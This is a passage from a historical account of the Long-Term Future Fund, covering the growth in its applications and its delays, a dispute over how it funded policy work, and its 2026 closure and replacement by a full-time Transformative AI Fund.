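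She had pushed hardest for replacing the three yearly rounds with rolling applications, an idea she credited to Gooen. She believed this had brought in good projects that other funders could not reach, but it also created far more work.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Acceptance rate | 16% | 30% |
| Total granted | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
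| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

Applications roughly quadrupled and the acceptance rate nearly doubled, so the number of grants rose almost eightfold. Better applicants, more money or lower standards could each explain the higher acceptance rate. Bergal had no particular reason to think that the quality of the grants had fallen, but the managers were checking each other less. They had scored and discussed applications as a group in 2019, whereas by 2023 a single manager usually assessed each application, and Bergal often gave the only second opinion.

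Her criticisms were mainly about how the fund treated applicants. Between January 2022 and April 2023, half of them waited more than 29 days for a decision. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, though a few very long waits raised it considerably. Managers typically worked 3 to 10 hours a week around other jobs, and nobody formally managed them. Application rounds had let them plan for a busy month, whereas rolling applications gave each manager many separate deadlines. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 made matters worse. Its founder had been a major donor to effective altruist causes, so more people now needed money from the fund, and each decision had higher stakes.

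Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame. She had also been slow to recruit, because she was not convinced that people doing good work elsewhere should take time away from it to assess grants. The managers no longer argued much with each other, and she said the fund's culture had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". She suggested hiring more managers or a full-time chair, returning to grant rounds, or letting managers give out money independently.

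She had stopped requiring detailed payout reports because the managers were overwhelmed, and had hoped they would write some on their own initiative. In retrospect, she thought it was obvious that they would not do so without encouragement. She still considered dropping the requirement and making disclosure optional to be good trade-offs, because she cared more about making additional good grants than about adding to public knowledge. Habryka's priority in April 2019 had been almost the opposite. Donors lost something either way, but without detailed reports they could not easily tell whether the additional grants were worth the lost information.

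One former manager was more critical. They had left for lack of time and then decided not to return, partly because they were sceptical of part-time grantmakers moving money mainly within their own social circles with little supervision. Critics had complained about this in April 2019. The former manager thought the fund had recruited from too small a group and wanted it to hire people with more time and less expertise.

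Giving What We Can reached similarly mixed conclusions in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*. It recommended the fund because it saw strong applicants, a good basic selection process, room for more money and no clearly better alternative. It also wanted the fund to make decisions faster and to expand, improve and diversify its records of the managers' reasoning. Its staff spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning, so the evaluation was mainly a check on how the fund made decisions, not a substitute for a review of what grantees had achieved.

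Bergal's departure also ended an overlap with Open Philanthropy that went back to the fund's first manager. She and the chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund had both joined Open Philanthropy, and EA Funds announced in *EA Funds organisational update* that they would step down to separate the organisations further.

### The policy projects that the fund seemed to invite

*Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (weeatquince, August 2022) accused the fund of inviting applications for policy work but almost never funding them. The fund listed "policy analysis" and "advocacy" among its interests, and EA Funds had advertised for applicants in online policy groups. But weeatquince could find only one published grant for influencing policy, made in 2019 to weeatquince's own project, a group in the British Parliament concerned with future generations.

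The post described five unsuccessful applications: one from an established think tank, three from people who wanted to start similar organisations, and one for a mass campaign. Some applicants had heard that their project carried serious risks that the managers could not specify, or that an anonymous person had vetoed it. The fund's staff had also told weeatquince that they held policy work to a higher standard, though they did not say so on the website.

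Bergal confirmed the higher standard but distinguished research about policy from direct contact with policymakers. The fund regularly supported the research, and in the previous year it had made about three grants involving direct contact, two of them for new projects. She worried that a poor project might promote a harmful policy, make an issue partisan, give officials a bad impression of everyone who cared about the long-term future, or discourage better people from entering the same area. She also did not think the field yet had many good, specific requests to make of governments about AI.

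Habryka was probably the manager most sceptical of policy work. Weeatquince's post said that he had asked in an interview whether all such work was a waste of time. Habryka objected to this description. He said he had wanted to know how the project would overcome obstacles that people in government often reported, and that he put similar questions to alignment researchers. He also thought the fund should be free to conclude that policy work was generally a poor use of its money. Weeatquince accepted the explanation and corrected the post.

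Another commenter thought the managers exaggerated the dangers, because passing any law requires support from many people with different interests, which tends to stop bad proposals. Carrick Flynn had just run for the US Congress on effective altruist themes, and the commenter saw no sign that this had made longtermism a partisan cause. The commenter added that funders rarely considered the harm that might follow from supporting nobody. Bergal replied that none of the rejected projects she remembered had seemed to offer a very large benefit, so even a moderate risk counted heavily against them.

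Weeatquince was also concerned about what happens when a manager consults several experts who disagree with each other. If three experts each object to 40% of proposals, for unrelated reasons, and any of them can stop a grant, only

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%

will survive, even though each expert would have approved 60%. Habryka said that the managers rarely asked more than one or two people. But he acknowledged that a negative opinion usually ended a policy application, and that they might be asking more experts about policy than about other subjects.

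The complaint was right about the fund's standards but less reliable about how often it made such grants. Habryka explained that nearly all policy applicants asked for privacy and that the managers often sent promising ones to private donors, so outsiders who counted published grants would get too low a number. But the fund could have published its higher standard without compromising applicants' privacy, and doing so would have saved some applicants weeks of work.

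A similar gap remained three years later. In *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI*, FJehn (2025) noted that the fund still welcomed applications on other catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war. FJehn, who had applied for such projects, could find no recent grants for risks other than AI and biosecurity. Donors had misunderstood the fund's priorities in much the same way in 2020.

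### The end of the fund and what replaced it

After Bergal left, EA Funds looked for a new chair. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, listed Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, as the fund's temporary manager. The search did not produce a lasting successor, and Parikh was still in charge when the managers decided to close the fund. The forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) dates the announcements of the closure and the replacement fund to 11 August 2026. By then the Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million.

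In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh explained that the fund was closing because many other funders now supported early work on AI safety and its managers had other projects that seemed more valuable. He also wanted to make unusual grants that were legally difficult for CEA. He acknowledged that the fund had become mostly concerned with AI over the last few years, which supports FJehn's observation. EA Funds gave the replacement fund a new name because Parikh thought the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation.

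About $3.7 million remained. The managers assigned roughly $0.9 million to the new fund and kept control of the other $2.8 million. They planned to distribute most of that $2.8 million through Lightcone Commons, a platform just started by Habryka, who was still one of the fund's managers. On the platform, evaluators rank projects, and donors choose whose rankings to follow and how much weight to give each. This partly resembles the allocation method the managers tried in April 2019. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* describes the platform as open to nonprofits, companies and individuals.

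Lightcone waived its 5% fee on the fund's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter supported the plan but said the bigger issue was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

EA Funds and CEA agreed to recombine on 1 July 2025. Under the terms in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, the new fund's managers recommend grants for CEA to check, as they did in the original arrangement. The fund also accepts applications at any time and expects most grants to be under $150,000.

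The biggest change is that Lowe Lundin runs the fund full time and is hiring a full-time colleague, with Parikh advising them. EA Funds points to its Animal Welfare Fund, whose annual fundraising rose from about $3 million to about $10 million after it appointed a full-time leader. Parikh was less sure that full-time staffing is the best way to choose grants. He thought full-time grantmakers had too little contact with the work they funded to develop deep knowledge of it, which is why the old fund had relied on part-time managers. But part-time managers had also caused many of the delays that Bergal described.

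EA Funds has also promised to explain its grants more regularly. The old fund kept a public database, but in the last few years it sometimes gave donors examples instead of full reports. *The grant decision boundary*, for instance, lists fictionalised projects based on applications the managers had narrowly accepted or rejected. It showed donors what extra money might fund without identifying anyone, but they could not use it to check a particular decision.

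In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin committed the new fund to quarterly reports, with the first due before the end of 2026. The reports are to include totals by subject and size, an assessment of impact, and write-ups of representative grants. Grantees can still ask for privacy, but the fund will count their grants in the totals. This is close to what Devon Fritz had proposed in 2021.

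Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that its earlier evaluation of the old fund does not apply to the new one, because the team and scope have changed. EA Funds has agreed to a new evaluation in early 2027, by which time Lundin's team should have made enough grants to assess.
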